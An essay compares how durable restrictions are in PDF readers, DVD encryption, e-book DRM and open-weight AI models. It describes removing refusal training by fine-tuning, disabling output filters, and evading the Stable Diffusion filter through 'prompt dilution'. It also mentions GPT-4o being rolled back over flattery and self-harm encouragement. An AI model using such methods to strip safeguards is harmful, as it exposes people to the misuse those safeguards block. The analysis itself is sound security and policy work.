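# Whether restrictions on software and AI models survive once users have the source code or the weights

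## Restrictions, source code and model weights

Makers of software and AI models often build in content restrictions, which are limits on what users may do with a program or model or get from it. An e-book program may display a novel but have no way to print it. A chat model may explain how vaccines work but decline to explain how to culture a pathogen. The maker can enforce a restriction when the program or model runs on the maker's own computers, but enforcement is harder once users have a copy they can change. Users of open source software have always had such copies, and since Meta released LLaMa in February 2023, so have users of many capable AI models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced downloadable models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

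Users who have the source code or model weights can eventually remove most restrictions, but most still have some value. Restrictions differ in durability, meaning how much money, time and skill it takes to remove them and how much function is lost in the process.

### Programs and models

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. In a document reader, it might include a line that amounts to "if the author has forbidden copying, switch off the Copy command". A tool called a compiler translates the source code into a compiled program, or binary, made up of the machine instructions that the computer carries out. Anyone with the source code, such as a user of the PDF reader Okular, can delete that line and compile the rest to get a reader that ignores the ban. Making the same change with only the binary is possible but harder, because the few instructions that perform the check must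 first be found among many thousands.

An AI model contains no such line. It consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. There are often billions of them, and they are set by training rather than written by hand. During training, a computer repeatedly has the model predict the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative contrasts a model with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel, developers can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary from the source, whereas even a language model's creators have trouble repeating its training.

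Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand medical notes so that it drafts new ones in the hospital's format. Refusal training, also called safety fine-tuning, uses examples that pair harmful requests, such as for a phishing e-mail or a bomb recipe, with polite refusals. After enough of these examples, the model declines similar requests, including many it was not trained on. A user who has the weights can then fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, which largely removes the refusals. This is one form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while running) in a way that weakens its restrictions.

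### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, whether or not the maker publishes the training data and code. People often call such models open source, but that older term implies more. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces it to the free software movement of the 1980s and '90s and its "four freedoms": to run a program, to study and modify it, to pass on copies, and to pass on modified copies. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most downloadable models don't qualify as open source because their developers withhold the training code and datasets, and some also attach restrictive licences. Meta does both with its Llama models.

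People disagree about how much a developer must publish for an AI model to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires the weights, the code for preparing the data and training the model, and whatever training data the developer can legally share. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought the definition far too lenient. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), he argued that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, a commenter similarly compared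 the weights to a compiled binary, and the data and code together to source code. The Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its training data.

The Initiative has the stronger argument on the narrow question of removing restrictions. Fine-tuning starts from the weights and needs none of the original data, so someone who has only the weights can do much more to alter the model than the comparison with a binary suggests. Weights are about as useful as source code for changing what the model does, although a user can learn much less from them about how it works, since there is no line to look up that makes it refuse.

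### The recipient as attacker

Digital rights management (DRM) means technical measures that limit how a buyer can copy or use a digital work. Copyright law calls bypassing these measures circumvention. Most DRM uses encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Modern encryption is extremely strong, and its source code is often public, so people might naturally expect the same of DRM.

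In August 2005, after Sun Microsystems had proposed an "open source DRM", readers of the weblog Boing Boing pointed out to the writer Cory Doctorow that SSL, the encryption then used for web purchases, has open source versions. Doctorow, who likened user-modifiable DRM to "dry water", replied that the two systems face different attackers. SSL lets a sender and a recipient communicate while keeping a third party from the cleartext, the unscrambled message. It does not restrict what the recipient does with the cleartext or the software. In DRM, the recipient is the attacker. The recipient needs the cleartext for the film to play, but must receive it only inside a player that prevents saving it. A recipient who can rewrite the player can add a save command.

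The computer scientist Edward Felten made the same point in *Why Unbreakable Codes Don't Make Unbreakable DRM* by comparing encryption to an armoured truck. Even if nobody can break into the truck while its doors are shut, it is useless unless someone opens them at the bank. With DRM, the robber runs the bank, so better armour doesn't help. Felten noted that unbreakable codes exist (Claude Shannon proved one unbreakable in 1949) but don't solve this problem.

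Doctorow's argument concerns players that users are free to modify. An earlier argument, in Schneier's *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (2000), also covers closed programs. Self-deleting e-mail, copy-protected music and unprintable documents all require software on the user's computer that the sender can trust. In Schneier's view, no such software exists, because the user controls the computer and can inspect the program as it runs, work out its design and disable the part that enforces the rule. Schneier cited online games such as Quake, where players' cheating programs had beaten every countermeasure, and Stephen King's *Riding the Bullet*, whose unprotected copies appeared two days after the supposedly secure e-book. These examples are anecdotes from one period of personal computing, but the argument depends more on who controls the machine. For that reason, Schneier allowed a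 partial exception for secure hardware, which might hold off professionals for a few years.

Someone who downloads a chat model is in a similar position, since they are both the model's user and the person its refusals restrict. One large difference is that the model's maker can leave out the answers to forbidden questions and the model can still be useful for nearly everything else. A studio cannot withhold a film in this way and still sell it, because the buyer has to be able to watch it unencrypted.

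### Where a restriction can sit

What a user must do to remove a restriction depends mainly on where the maker put it.

The restriction can be a check in the code. The program can do the forbidden thing but first tests whether it is allowed to, as with the copy ban in the document reader, so removing the test removes the restriction. Filters that scan a model's inputs or outputs from outside the model are also restrictions of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as valuable to release alongside an open-weight model but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

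A maker can rely instead on a secret inside the program, usually a decryption key. Deleting a check doesn't help the user then, because the file is unreadable without the key. But the program needs the key to work, so the key must be somewhere on the user's machine, where someone can find it, as happened with DVD encryption.

Hardware or a server that the user does not control can also enforce a restriction. Trusted hardware is a chip that runs only approved code and keeps its keys hidden from the device's owner. Users of a closed chat model send requests to a server and get back answers, while the weights and filters stay with the company. In both cases, editing one's own software does not change what the chip or server allows. An ordinary open-weight release does not have this protection.

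Finally, the software or model may lack the ability itself, so the user has no restriction to remove and must supply what is missing. For AI models, the main method is data filtering, which means taking texts or images on a subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes filtering as one of the most durable defences now available, because a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. It also notes that a user can get around filtering by giving the model the missing information while it runs, for instance through a search tool. Further training can also restore the knowledge, a process called relearning.

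The cases below cover checks, secrets, locked hardware and missing knowledge, in that order. Refusal training doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. It resembles a check because the model usually still has the ability behind the refusal, but there is no separate test to delete. The refusal is a tendency spread through the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Refusal training differs from the other three because it involves no key, runs on the user's own machine, and leaves the knowledge in the model. This section covers it between locked hardware and missing knowledge, along with attempts to make it harder to remove.

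### Measuring durability

Nearly every restriction can be removed, so asking whether removal is possible is seldom useful. Schneier wrote that a manufacturer can only make the skilled attacker's task harder. Casper and colleagues take the same position on models. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make this work sufficiently onerous. Four measures are more informative than whether a restriction can be removed.

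Restrictions differ most obviously in the skill and resources needed to remove them the first time. Deleting a line of source code takes minutes, while getting a key out of a chip may require a laboratory. Removing a model's restrictions takes computing time and expertise, and Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need a good deal of both even to run. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of tampering it withstands before its restrictions fail.

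Removing a restriction may also impair other functions. A document reader works exactly as before without its copy check, but a model that someone has fine-tuned carelessly may lose some of its skill at reasoning or writing along with its refusals. A user who wanted that skill then gains less than it seems.

Another measure of a restriction is whether one person can remove it for everyone. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft, called this "break once, break everywhere". A system is weak in this sense if a method that defeats one copy of the player defeats all the others, and strong if knowledge gained from one copy is useless on the next. A strong system protects the players better than the films, because a single unprotected film can circulate by itself. Felten, writing about the paper on Freedom to Tinker, called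 that "break once, infringe anywhere". Biddle and colleagues thought that even a weak system would be highly effective if people could share copies only within small, isolated groups. Open-weight models are weak by this measure because every downloaded copy is identical and the stripped model is itself a file that others can download, so only one person has to remove the restrictions.

The last measure is whether the maker can repair the restriction later. Sellers of DRM expect it to be broken, and Biddle and colleagues list the vendor's ability to update it after release as a normal feature of such systems. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with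 over 3 million downloads a month. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

A restriction can score badly on all four and still bind most people. "Against the average user, anything works," Schneier wrote, while nothing works against the skilled attacker; copy protection "keeps the honest honest", which is sometimes good enough. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but they worry about the highly motivated minority. The two groups are hard to keep separate, however. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine and public tools, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. They emphasize movement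 between these tiers more than any single tier, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to run. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the restriction. A publisher who wants to discourage casual copying can tolerate a few experts as long as their copies stay obscure, but a restriction that stops only most users does little for a developer trying to keep weapons knowledge from one capable and malicious person.

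## Checks in published code: PDF readers and Stable Diffusion's safety filter

A check is easy to delete from source code, but developers of free PDF readers still argued on and off from 2001 to 2017 about whether to delete one. In August 2022, Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with another check, a safety filter. Neither check could stop a determined user, but both affected people who didn't know about them or never got round to changing them, so the arguments over PDF readers were mostly about defaults.

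### Permission flags in PDF files

A PDF file can carry permission flags, each a single bit (1 or 0) that records whether the file's author allows an action such as printing the document, copying its text or adding notes. In *Okular, Debian, and copy restrictions*, a June 2009 article for the Linux news site LWN, Jonathan Corbet wrote that nothing in the format actively prevents the forbidden actions and that the flags are "simply instructions" for the program that opens the file. If the flag for copying is 0, a program that follows the flags shows an error message instead of copying the text, but a program that doesn't check the flag copies it anyway.

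PDF also has real encryption, which is easy to confuse with the flags. If the author sets a user password, nobody can read the file without it. A restricted file may instead have only an owner password, which isn't needed to read the file. The blog post *DRM in free software* gives an example. The PDF reader must have the text to draw the page, so only the program's own code stops the user from copying it.

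Adobe, which designed PDF, left it to the developers of PDF readers to enforce a document's permissions. In a 2005 discussion of Evince, the GNOME desktop's document viewer, Bryan Clark of the software company Red Hat quoted Adobe's manual, according to which it is "up to the implementors of PDF consumer applications" to respect the author's intent. Clark took this to mean that Adobe knew it could not both publish an open specification and force everyone who used it to enforce the permissions.

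Some authors have good reasons to set the flags. In a March 2001 discussion of Sould's *Debian, XPDF and Copyrights*, a story on the discussion site Slashdot, a commenter who had worked in manufacturing described companies that forbade printing so that workers on the line would read the current instructions on screen instead of an old printout. Other commenters described flags that helped nobody. One had a government form that was meant to be printed but had the protection switched on. Another had worked with a technical writer who locked the main manual so thoroughly that the company's own support staff couldn't print or quote from it. The same commenter worried about blind people, who may have to convert a document to plain text to read it.

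### xpdf

The Slashdot argument was about xpdf, a free PDF reader by Derek Noonburg that followed the flags. That month Adam Langley, a developer of the file-sharing network Freenet, had asked Debian to remove the check. Debian is a volunteer project that assembles thousands of free programs into an operating system. Each program has a Debian maintainer, who can apply patches, which are small files of edits, to its source code before users get it. Langley sent a patch to xpdf's Debian maintainer, Hamish Moffatt, and argued that Noonburg was free to put the check into xpdf but that Debian shouldn't be a party to it.

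Moffatt pointed to Noonburg's published reasons for keeping the check. Noonburg distributed xpdf under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone change and share a program as long as they pass on the same rights. He thought it would be "very hypocritical" to ask people to honour those terms and then help them bypass another author's wishes. One Slashdot commenter made the good point in reply that free software licences restrict how people redistribute a program, not what they do with it in private, whereas xpdf's check stopped people from printing a document at home. Langley treated his own code as public domain, so the comparison did not apply to him.

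Moffatt asked Langley to consult Debian's developers and promised to follow the majority. Langley gathered from the first replies that people disliked the check but wanted to give some weight to authors' wishes. Langley's second patch therefore left the check on by default but added a switch to override it and mentioned the switch in the error message. Moffatt agreed, and reworded the message to say that the author "has requested" that users not copy or print. Another participant, Sampo Niskanen, feared that scripts written to use the switch would fail with the original xpdf. Niskanen preferred to allow everything and perhaps print a warning, but Moffatt still planned to add the switch.

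Debian's changelog for xpdf has no entry for that switch. Instead, on 22 May 2002, Moffatt applied a patch that simply allowed copying and printing of protected files. He did not need Noonburg's agreement, since the GPL lets anyone distribute a changed version. In March 2005 Moffatt added a note to the altered source files saying that Debian had modified them, as xpdf's developer had requested. Debian's much later xpdf 3.04-4 package still carried a patch to remove the permission checks, consisting of sixteen added lines in three files.

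In Biddle and colleagues' terms, one person could break this restriction for everyone. Moffatt had made the change, so Debian's xpdf users didn't have to edit any code or find a setting. Debian treated another program, pdftk, similarly. The original refused to process restricted files and had no override option, according to *DRM in free software*. Debian's version prints a warning asking the user to respect copyright, then processes the file.

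### Okular

In late May 2009, John Goerzen tried to copy text from a PDF in Okular, the KDE desktop's document viewer, and got the message "Copy forbidden by DRM." Okular still offered to read the passage aloud, and according to Corbet it would also save that part of the page as a picture. Another program on Goerzen's computer converted the whole file to text instantly. In *Bug#531221*, a report to Debian, Goerzen asked why people were putting code into Debian that limited users' freedom, and whether Debian could patch it out.

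Okular's maintainer, Pino Toscano, replied that users could turn the check off in the preferences and that anyone who felt restricted should complain to Adobe. Goerzen answered that the computer was running Okular's code, not Adobe's, and that Okular's developers had chosen to write the check. Goerzen wanted it off by default, with an error message that told people where to find the setting, and also proposed removing the check from Debian's version.

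Toscano defended the default by saying that Okular should follow the PDF format. Some companies used the flags to keep documents from leaking, Toscano argued, and they would be right to complain if Okular ignored part of the format. People who disliked DRM could use the setting. Toscano added that developers' power to disable restrictions didn't mean they should behave "like crackers". Goerzen replied that specifications exist so that different programs can work together, and that ignoring the copying flag doesn't make a reader incompatible with anything.

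Goerzen was right about compatibility. What the specification requires is less clear, because the line that Clark quoted could mean either that developers may choose whether to respect the flags or that they must. Business needs are a good reason to have a setting but a weak reason to turn it on for everybody. Aaron Seigo, another KDE developer, came close to conceding this in a post quoted in Techrights' *How KDE Defeated DRM (and What Linux Might Do Next)* (2009). Seigo called the flags misguided and "demonstrably ineffective", but said that some organisations had to respect them for contractual or legal reasons, so KDE made it an option. Those organisations could instead switch the check on for their own staff.

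GNOME had already set up Evince that way. Burger (2006), in *Set override_restrictions by default*, asked its developers to ignore the flags unless someone chose otherwise. Jeroen Hoek, a student who was writing a bachelor's essay from journal articles in PDF, agreed that non-technical users should not have to search through a configuration system to get sensible behaviour. One of the developers, Wouter Bolsterlee, first wanted to reject the request because the specification seemed to require the check, but supported it after reading the specification. Another suggested deleting the setting altogether, since it gave people only "imaginary protection". The team kept it for administrators and changed the default on 24 January 2008. Burger had objected to leaving the decision to Linux distributions such as Debian because most would not bother.

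The response to Goerzen's report in 2009 confirmed this. Modestas Vainius told Goerzen that nobody on Debian's KDE team supported patching Okular and that the decision was the team's to make. According to a reader in LWN's *Comments on "Okular, Debian, and copy restrictions"* (2009), Goerzen had been willing to accept a dialog box explaining how to turn the check off. A Debian maintainer rejected this too, partly because it would be hard to add at the packaging stage. Cofer's *FS#14940* (2009) made a similar request to another distribution, Arch Linux, which closed it within five days and referred the user to KDE. Debian was now shipping xpdf without the check and Okular with it. A patch was easy to write for either program, so the difference came from what each program's maintainers thought the default should be.

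The dispute came up again on 12 November 2017, when Donenfeld sent KDE a patch that removed the check, in *Do not enforce copy and paste restrictions in Okular*. Donenfeld argued that KDE had no legal duty to enforce the flags and that even Google Drive's PDF viewer for Android ignored them. Dennis Knorr replied that home users could reasonably turn the check off but that companies might need a version their staff could not change. Albert Astals Cid rejected the patch for KDE, saying that Okular already allowed "almost infinite configuration" and that people had discussed the subject countless times.

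Okular still has the "Obey DRM limitations" setting. The current edition of *The Okular Handbook* (Astals Cid and Toscano, 2026) is dated February 2026, and KDE's page on the general settings lists the option, with a note that some configurations of Okular do not offer it. KDE UserBase Wiki's *Okular* page describes the check as on by default.

### Who changes the setting

The 2017 exchange is also a small piece of evidence about defaults. Donenfeld knew Okular's source code well enough to write a working patch but had not noticed the checkbox that did the same thing. About seven hours after sending the patch, Donenfeld wrote, "Just saw the option, a bit late," but still argued that the option should be off by default and threatened to force it off in Gentoo, another Linux distribution.

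Less expert users had the same trouble. In 2014 Gregor Mi reported in *Bug 341999* that Okular would not let people annotate certain files, including one from Mi's bank. Astals Cid explained the setting, and about nine minutes later Mi had found it and everything worked. In 2020 Astals Cid gave the same advice in *Using Review tools on a password-protected file* to a user named Dave, who had a similar problem. Dave thanked him but doubted that anyone unfamiliar with the jargon would understand an option called "Obey DRM limitations". An administrator can also change the default for everyone on a computer. When somebody explained this in the Debian bug report in January 2011, a user named Alan remarked that no documentation seemed to mention the file involved.

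For these people the check lasted until someone told them about the setting, which took a few seconds to change. But complaints like theirs come only from users who noticed the restriction and wrote in, so they don't show what share of Okular's users leave the setting unchanged.

A check that is this easy to remove can still be useful. One LWN commenter argued that Okular's check should be judged by whether it prevented serious mistakes, since nobody in the debate thought it could absolutely prevent copying. The check tells users what the author wants and takes some extra effort to bypass. This is a sensible defence of a reminder, but it works only if users understand the message. The commenter suggested that Okular say the author had requested no copying and explain how to copy anyway, much as Moffatt had planned for xpdf in 2001. According to *DRM in free software*, the font editor FontForge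 takes this approach. When someone opens a font marked as restricted, it asks whether they have the owner's permission and lets them edit the font if they say yes.

### Stable Diffusion's safety filter

A PDF flag records a yes or no that the author has already decided, but a program that makes pictures has to work out whether each new picture is forbidden. Stable Diffusion generates an image from a written description, or prompt. Stability AI released it to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public twelve days later, with a filter meant to block explicit images. The filter had almost no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it did from the public code.

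The filter checked each image after the model had finished it and before the user saw it. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a picture of a naked person should end up close to the word "nudity". The filter compared the image's embedding with those of 17 forbidden concepts using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. This is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold, and if the image's similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black picture. If the image was close to any of three other "special care" concepts, the filter lowered all 17 thresholds.

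The published code contained the embeddings of the forbidden concepts but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of likely terms through CLIP and looking for embeddings that matched the published ones. They found exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts and very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts described children. The filter had no concept for violence or gore, so violent images passed, including violent images of children.

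The filter also made mistakes about nudity. Adding unrelated detail to a prompt often got a sexual image through, because the embedding reflects the whole picture and the forbidden part then makes up less of it. Rando and colleagues called this prompt dilution, and one such prompt evaded the filter about half the time. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The researchers found these examples by trial and error, so the results don't measure error rates in ordinary use, but they show that the filter was unreliable even without tampering.

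People who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers did not need prompt dilution. The filter ran after the model had generated the image, and its code was separate from the model's weights. Users could therefore remove the filter without retraining the model or changing the image. Even Stability AI first shared the model without the filter. Researchers with early access had the model for more than a week before the developers added the filter, three days before the public launch.

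Dilution matters more when someone else runs the software. Visitors to a website built on Stable Diffusion cannot edit the site's code, so the filter applies to them for as long as the site's developer keeps it. Rando and colleagues were mainly worried about such developers, who may well want a filter that works. A developer who kept the default could easily assume that it covered violence, and had no documentation to correct this. The Stable Diffusion team told the researchers that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues considered this a valid concern but thought that secrecy did more harm than good, because it kept developers from noticing the gaps and adding stronger filters of their own. After releasing their paper, the researchers learned that LAION, a group that publishes image datasets, had the words in plain text in a public repository.

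Publishing the list would have helped developers who wanted to keep the filter, but would have made no difference to users who wanted to remove it. Rando and colleagues expected that removing sensitive images from the training data would prevent misuse much more effectively than any filter on the output.

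## Secrets inside software: DVDs, e-books and games

A user can delete the copy check from a PDF reader because the program can already read the document. Deleting the check from a film player would leave the film scrambled, since the player also needs a decryption key. The maker therefore has to put a key or other secret into software on the user's own computer, where the user can look for it. DVD encryption, the e-book system Readium LCP and the game protection Denuvo all depend on such secrets. The software DVD players and Denuvo were closed programs, whereas most of LCP's code is public, so comparing them gives some idea of how much difference publishing the source code makes.

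### How a DVD player unlocks a disc

The big film studios adopted the Content Scramble System, or CSS, in 1996 and started selling DVDs early in 1997. Judge Kaplan set out its history in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a lawsuit over DVD-copying software. Companies needed a CSS licence to make DVD players. The licence imposed strict security rules and banned any digital output that people could use for copying. Hundreds of manufacturers had one by the time of the trial.

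CSS used several layers of 40-bit keys, which Stevenson (1999) describes in detail in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*. Each player contained a few player keys. Each disc had its own disc key and carried 409 encrypted copies of it, one for each player key in the system. The player decrypted the copy that matched one of its keys, then used a test value on the disc to check the result. It used the disc key to decrypt a title key, and used the title key to work out how to unscramble each 2,048-byte block of the film.

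The 409 copies let the studios respond if a player key leaked. They could leave the matching copy off new discs, and players with other keys would still work. But this would not protect discs already sold, and it could stop people who had bought a legitimate player with the leaked key from watching new films.

### How DVD encryption was broken

In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by pseudonyms took apart a licensed software player and found the CSS algorithm and keys. They used these to write DeCSS, a small program that saved an unencrypted copy of a film. Patrizio (1999), in *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch*, reported that licensees were supposed to encrypt the key inside their software, but Xing Technologies had neglected to. Starting from the Xing key, the group guessed more than 170 others by trial and error, so dropping Xing's key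 from future discs would not have stopped the copying.

Nobody had published any source code at this point. Johansen's group needed only the compiled player, which anyone could get.

Source code for the algorithm appeared soon afterwards in an anonymous post to a mailing list for programmers who wanted to play DVDs on Linux. Stevenson studied it and showed on 8 November that an attacker did not need a player key, so the films would have been unprotected even if every manufacturer had hidden its keys perfectly. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker can check each guess against the test value on the disc. Some people had already found disc keys by trying the values one after another, but Stevenson found flaws in the cipher that cut the work to about 2^25 steps, or 34 million. A 450 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary home computer of the time, could then recover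 a disc key in less than 18 seconds.

Publication therefore made a second, more thorough break easier. Widescreen Review quoted Greg Maxwell, a member of the Linux group, who thought someone would inevitably have cracked the encryption but that the algorithm's release probably made it happen sooner. Secrecy may have helped CSS last two and a half years, although part of the reason may be that few people owned a DVD drive in 1997. But secrecy also meant that the studios relied on a cipher outside experts had never examined, and a single analyst found its worst flaws within weeks of seeing it.

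A better cipher would have prevented Stevenson's attack but not Johansen's. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) pointed out that even with triple-DES, a much stronger cipher, the player would have to hold the decryption key and the unscrambled film in the computer's memory, where a skilled user could take either. Schneier thought that disguising the player's code only delayed attackers by "a couple of extra weeks".

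Kaplan found that films looked virtually identical to the originals after DeCSS removed their CSS encryption, and that hundreds of websites were offering the program within months. File size was a bigger obstacle for a while. Patrizio noted that a film took up between 4.7 and 9.4 gigabytes, too much for the recordable DVDs then on sale, and that larger discs were due the following year.

### Whether DRM can be open

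In February 2007 Steve Jobs, then the head of Apple, published an essay urging record companies to let Apple sell music without DRM. He argued that every DRM system, however good its encryption, depends on hiding keys on the user's computer or music player. For this reason, Swartz (2007) concluded in *The Logic of Open DRM* that "Open DRM is an oxymoron." Songs from Apple's iTunes store came encrypted, and only Apple's software had the key, so Apple could control what buyers did with them. An open system would have to give the key to anyone who made a music player. Those people could then do whatever they liked with the songs, and if one of them put the key on the internet, so could everybody else.

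A commenter objected that real systems don't share a single key. Each device can have its own, perhaps on a tamper-resistant smart card, and the manufacturer can promise by contract to protect it. If a key leaks, the music service stops supplying that device. Swartz replied that the argument was only about software like iTunes, where smart cards were impractical.

Both were right, because "open" can mean two things. A DRM system can be open to any company that signs a contract and keeps the secrets, as CSS was to hundreds of manufacturers. It cannot be open in the free software sense, because users could then add a save command to the player, as Doctorow pointed out.

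### Readium LCP

Readium LCP (Licensed Content Protection) is about as open as DRM can be. EDRLab, a non-profit organisation in Paris, developed it for e-books at the request of large French publishers who wanted an alternative to Adobe's system. The specification is an international standard, and most of the software is open source. Libraries use it for loans, which have to stop working after a few weeks. According to EDRLab's *Readium LCP* overview for 2026, LCP covers more than 12 million e-books in over 100 countries.

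Terence Eden, a British technology blogger, worked through the purchase of an LCP-protected e-book in *Some thoughts on LCP eBook DRM*. The bookseller sends the buyer a small licence file, which contains a link to the book, a hint for the buyer's passphrase and an encrypted content key. The book is a zip archive of web pages, pictures and fonts. Anyone can see its title and cover, but the rest is encrypted with AES-256, a strong cipher whose design is public.

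To open the book, the buyer enters the passphrase, which may be as simple as a library card number, in the reading app. The app puts the passphrase through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a number of fixed length. It then changes this number using a secret recipe, which EDRLab calls an encryption profile. The result unlocks the content key, which unlocks the book. The buyer already knows the passphrase, and anybody can look up the hash function and the cipher, so the profile is what stops a buyer from opening the book in a program that EDRLab has not certified.

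EDRLab publishes one basic profile, which it says gives no security, so that developers can test their apps. The profiles for real books come in a small compiled library, which developers receive only after signing an agreement. In its questions and answers, also titled *Readium LCP*, EDRLab says that keeping this part closed is "key to avoiding the open-source software being used for hacking" protected books. It offers no version for web apps for the same reason. A browser lets users see the code it runs, so a secret would not stay hidden there for long. EDRLab thus accepts Swartz's point and has tried to make the secret part as small as possible.

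Bill Rosenblatt, one of LCP's designers, had argued in 2016 that opening the rest of the code would do little harm. In Copyright and Technology's *Readium LCP and Open Source DRM*, he answered a commenter who thought an open source DRM would be much easier to break. He replied that an attacker has to analyse the machine code that runs on the device, and that the source is a good guide to where the keys are if the developer compiles it in the usual way. But a developer can also scramble the machine code, differently for each device, and make the app shut down when it detects a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. Knowing the source then helps much less, and a method that works on one device may fail on the next. Rosenblatt added that openness lets people fix some security holes faster.

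This is a reasonable defence of publishing most of the code, but it also shows that the published part has little to do with the protection. The security comes from the keys and the scrambling, which EDRLab and its licensees keep secret. An LCP app rebuilt from the public source can't open a protected book.

DeDRM, a project that makes tools for removing e-book protection, published a method that defeated the secret part of LCP 1.0. It took the code down after legal threats, but Eden found it easy to get elsewhere. In 2024 EDRLab replaced the broken profile with ten new ones. Each bookseller or library service now uses one chosen at random and can switch to another. As of March 2025, Eden expected any available removal tool to work only on the old profile.

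So EDRLab could repair LCP for new books, whereas the studios could not repair CSS. Having ten profiles also limits the damage if only one leaks. But it may not help much against someone who takes apart a whole app, because any certified app can open a book from any seller and so presumably contains all ten.

### Copying a book without its key

*Extracting content from an LCP "protected" ePub* describes how Eden got an unprotected copy of an LCP book in March 2025 without finding the profile or any key. Eden used Thorium, EDRLab's own free reading program, which is mostly open source and runs on the same kind of engine as a web browser. Thorium has to decrypt the book to display it, and its built-in debugging features gave access to the decrypted text and pictures. Eden saved these and put the book back together by hand. The method was slow, and the saved pages had some of Thorium's own code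 mixed in, but the pictures were at full resolution.

Eden's method worked because of the problem Schneier had described in 1999, not because Thorium is open source. Eden did not change Thorium's source code or rely on reading it. A closed program built on the same engine would have had the same weakness if its makers had left the debugging features on.

Before publishing, Eden heard from a senior member of the Readium consortium, who congratulated him and asked him to reconsider. The member worried mainly that "from a manual solution, others will create a one-click solution." The member also warned that if LCP failed, publishers might go back to systems that were worse for readers, and EDRLab would have to spend time on security that it had meant to spend on features for blind and dyslexic people. Eden answered that he wanted to read his books on a device of his choice. He said his e-reader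 would never get an update for LCP, and the developers of his usual reading program had told him they could not afford certification. The member thought the developers had overestimated the fee.

EDRLab responded to the discovery. Readers commenting on Eden's post reported that Thorium 3.3.0 shut down immediately if started with debugging on, and that the version Eden used had been removed from its official download page. Copies were still available elsewhere. Thorium 3.4 also blocked copying to the clipboard, but one commenter soon got round that. These few anecdotes from motivated people suggest that EDRLab can keep making its restrictions harder to get round, but can't easily withdraw a program people have already downloaded.

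LCP may not need to do much better than this to serve its purpose. EDRLab sets no strict limit on the number of devices and lets readers share a book with family or friends. If someone posts a licence and its passphrase online, the bookseller will notice the sudden rise in registered devices and can revoke the licence. Most library borrowers will let a loan expire. Anyone determined to keep the book can also take pictures of the pages and use software to turn them into text, as Eden had shown in an earlier post, and no change to the encryption would prevent that.

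### Whether code can be published but unreadable

Rosenblatt's defence of LCP relied on obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. If obfuscation worked perfectly, a maker could publish a complete player with the key inside, and nobody could find the key. Cryptographers have studied whether this is possible.

Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and colleagues gave the best-known negative answer in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). Their standard, called a virtual black box, requires that anything people can efficiently learn from a program's scrambled code, they could also learn just by running the program on inputs of their choice and looking at the outputs. A player that met this standard would reveal no more about its key than a player running on a distant server.

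Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof starts with two programs that share two long, random secrets, *a* and *b*. Program C outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and zero for any other input. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone has the scrambled code of both programs. They can give C to D as input, and D will output 1, because the scrambled C still does what C does. If they could only send inputs to the two programs, they would have no code for C to give to D. They would also have almost no chance of guessing *a*, so they couldn't tell C from a program that always outputs zero. The scrambled code therefore lets people learn something that they couldn't learn from the outputs alone. Barak and colleagues then combine the pair into a single program that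 no method can turn into a virtual black box.

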